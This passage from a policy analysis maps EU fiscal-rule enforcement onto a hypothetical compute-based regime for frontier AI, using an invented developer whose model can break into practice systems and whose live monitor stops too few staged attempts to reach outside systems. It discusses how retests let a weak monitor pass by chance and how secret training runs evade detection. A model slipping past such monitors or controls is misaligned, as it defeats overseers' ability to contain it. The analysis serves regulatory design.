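In the check on 12 May, the model breaks into practice computer systems without help. Under the plan, a model with this ability needs a live monitor that stops at least 95 of 100 staged attempts to reach outside systems. Larkfield's monitor stops 78. The panel immediately cuts the model off from the internet and gives Larkfield two weeks to repair the monitor. Training may continue at half speed, much as a government with an excessive deficit may keep spending on a stricter path.

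By 29 May the monitor stops 84 attempts, which is still too few. The halt then forbids all training and all use of the model except for repairs. It lapses after 30 days unless the regulator gives reasons for renewing it.

Larkfield passes on 24 June with 98, but the panel must limit the number of retests. A monitor that really stops only 92% of attempts would pass a single test about 18% of the time, and at least one of three tests about 45% of the time.

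The fine is 0.2% of turnover for the overshoot, plus 0.05% for each of the 26 days from 30 May to 24 June. This comes to €150 million, half the AI Act's maximum. If each month of delay costs Larkfield 1% of its turnover, as in the earlier example, the halt costs it about €87 million more.

The case then goes into abeyance. It closes only after three months of accurate reports and another successful test.

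After paying the fine, Larkfield would still have a model trained with 28% more compute than it had declared. The panel could instead order Larkfield to delete that model and go back to a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) from before the overshoot. The Pact has no equivalent remedy, because a government cannot take back money it has already spent. Larkfield's staff would keep what they had learned, but deleting the model and going back to the checkpoint would remove more of the gain than a fine does.

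### An honest mistake

Suppose instead that Larkfield bases its reports on chips working at 40% of their theoretical speed, when they actually average 48%. Its first weekly report gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP, but the data centre's logs show 8.4 × 10^25. The regulator points out the difference, and Larkfield corrects its report and finishes the run in 50 days instead of 60. The regulator doesn't open a case, and the mistake is recorded as a correction.

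Without the logs, Larkfield would have trained for the full 60 days and unknowingly used 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 20% more than it declared. Its estimate would have been within the 30% margin that the Commission's guidelines currently allow. A regime that allows only a 10% overshoot therefore can't rely on estimates that may be off by 30%.

A dishonest developer could also claim to have made a mistake. The regulator can't tell from one error whether it was deliberate, but it can compare several runs. If honest errors are equally likely in either direction, five underestimates in a row would happen by chance one time in 32. That would be a good reason for an inspection, but it wouldn't prove intent, because the developer may be using the same faulty method each time.

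### A concealed run

In the second variation, Larkfield keeps to its declared plan but secretly trains another model elsewhere. The routine stage cannot detect the second run because there is no plan or report for it, so Larkfield's record looks perfect. In Greece's case, Eurostat had a set of accounts it could question.

A case can start only with a tip from an employee, an unexplained electricity bill or a random inspection. The first step should be an order to stop the run and seal the chips, without the usual warnings. False reporting would bring a separate fine, as it does under the Pact.

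A second cluster as large as Larkfield's would be difficult to hide because it would draw around 400 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. Clusters of fewer than 100 may be very hard to find.

Random visits would add only limited deterrence. If inspectors visit a site at random, once a year on average, the chance of a visit during a 60-day run is about 15%. Even if every such visit exposed the run, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would mean an expected fine of about 0.45% of turnover. If a month's head start is worth 1% of turnover, as assumed earlier, Larkfield would profit on average from a secret run that put it more than two weeks ahead. The regime fails completely if nobody finds the run,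 or if it happens in a country that refuses inspections. Registers of chips and protection for employees who report violations, both of which are in the draft treaty, would help more here than anything in the Pact.

### A dangerous model below the compute limit

In the third variation, Larkfield trains a smaller model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is below the 10^26 threshold, so the model needs no plan or checks. After Larkfield does more work on the training methods and uses more computation for each answer, the model is as good as the larger one at breaking into computer systems.

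This is quite plausible. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training may need only 10^24 if the model uses more computation when answering. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had warned that nearly every major law on frontier AI assumed that larger initial training runs were the main source of new abilities.

The regime described so far has no way to deal with this model. It needs a second trigger that requires developers to report any model that reaches a listed capability level, however little compute they used. The panel could then go straight to restricting the dangerous function and setting a deadline for safeguards. It wouldn't fine Larkfield, which hasn't broken any rule. But this only works if Larkfield tests the model properly and reports the result. If it publishes the weights first, neither stage of the regime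 can do much.

The new model would also be a reason to lower the compute threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting thresholds when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. Larkfield's earlier model had used 7 × 10^26 FLOP when it failed its check, almost nine times as much as the new model. Dividing the threshold by the same factor would lower it to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the EU's current threshold. Many more developers would then have to submit plans.

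### Objections to the whole regime

The regime could make weak enforcement look respectable. Larkfield breaks its plan and misses its deadline, but it pays 1.5% of its turnover and ends up with a larger model and a closed case. It can also tell customers that the regulator endorsed its training plan. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that regulators find it hard to justify stringent penalties for isolated failures, because no system can prevent every risk. Their enforcement policies often imply that a company which followed official guidance only has to fix the problem for the future, so a strict duty can gradually become a duty to make reasonable efforts.

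Besides objecting to the size of the fine, Scher and colleagues would say that nobody should have trained Larkfield's model. They argue that the world has to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise have to control its use as well as further training. Larkfield's model already exists by 12 May, so the rest of the procedure comes too late to prevent its training. If they are right about the danger, a better timetable doesn't answer this objection.

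The regime would also favour large developers. If the plan, the logs and the outside tests cost €20 million for each run, that would be 0.2% of Larkfield's turnover, but 10% for a company with a turnover of €200 million. The regulator could offset this by paying for the checks. A cap could entrench the leaders even more, because they could keep using models trained before it took effect, while newcomers could neither train equally large ones nor get the older models from the regulator.

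Finally, developers could train their models outside the EU. Larkfield could rent chips abroad and use the finished model there, even if the EU refused to let it sell the model in Europe. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, another country might catch up in a couple of years unless they enforced the pause worldwide. Few frontier developers train their models in the EU, so a regime that covers only the EU would probably slow the leaders less than either of these pauses, and might mostly push future data centres out of Europe.

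### Which parts of the fiscal system carry over

| Part of the fiscal system | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference values | Needs changing | Compute figures go out of date quickly and miss some dangerous models |
| Unanimous vote to change the values | Does not fit | Revisions have to be fast |
| Plans that need outside approval | Carries over | Developers shouldn't set their own limits |
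| Commission's trajectory as a fallback | Carries over | A weak plan shouldn't free a developer from limits |
| Net expenditure path | Needs changing | Compute can follow a yearly or weekly path, but safeguards have no common unit |
| Control account | Needs changing | Needs separate tallies, without credits or resets |
| Eurostat's checks | Needs changing | Logs can confirm compute, but tests can't show everything a model can do |
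| Fines for false figures | Carries over | The regulator needn't prove that the model was dangerous |
| Relevant factors | Needs changing | They can excuse a late report, but not a missing safeguard on a dangerous model |
| Deadlines for effective action | Needs changing | Days or weeks instead of months, with restrictions in the meantime |
| Abeyance | Carries over | Monitoring continues after the developer starts to comply |
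| Closure based on results | Carries over | Promises are easy to make |
| Small fines | Needs changing | An early release can be worth far more |
| Ministers judging each other | Does not fit | A regulator can judge companies, though the problem returns under a treaty |
| Reverse qualified majority | Needs changing | A panel can use the same default without the complicated vote |
| Suspension of EU funds | Does not fit | Most frontier developers don't depend on EU money |
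| National escape clause | Needs changing | Outside approval is useful, but a race with rivals may have no end date |
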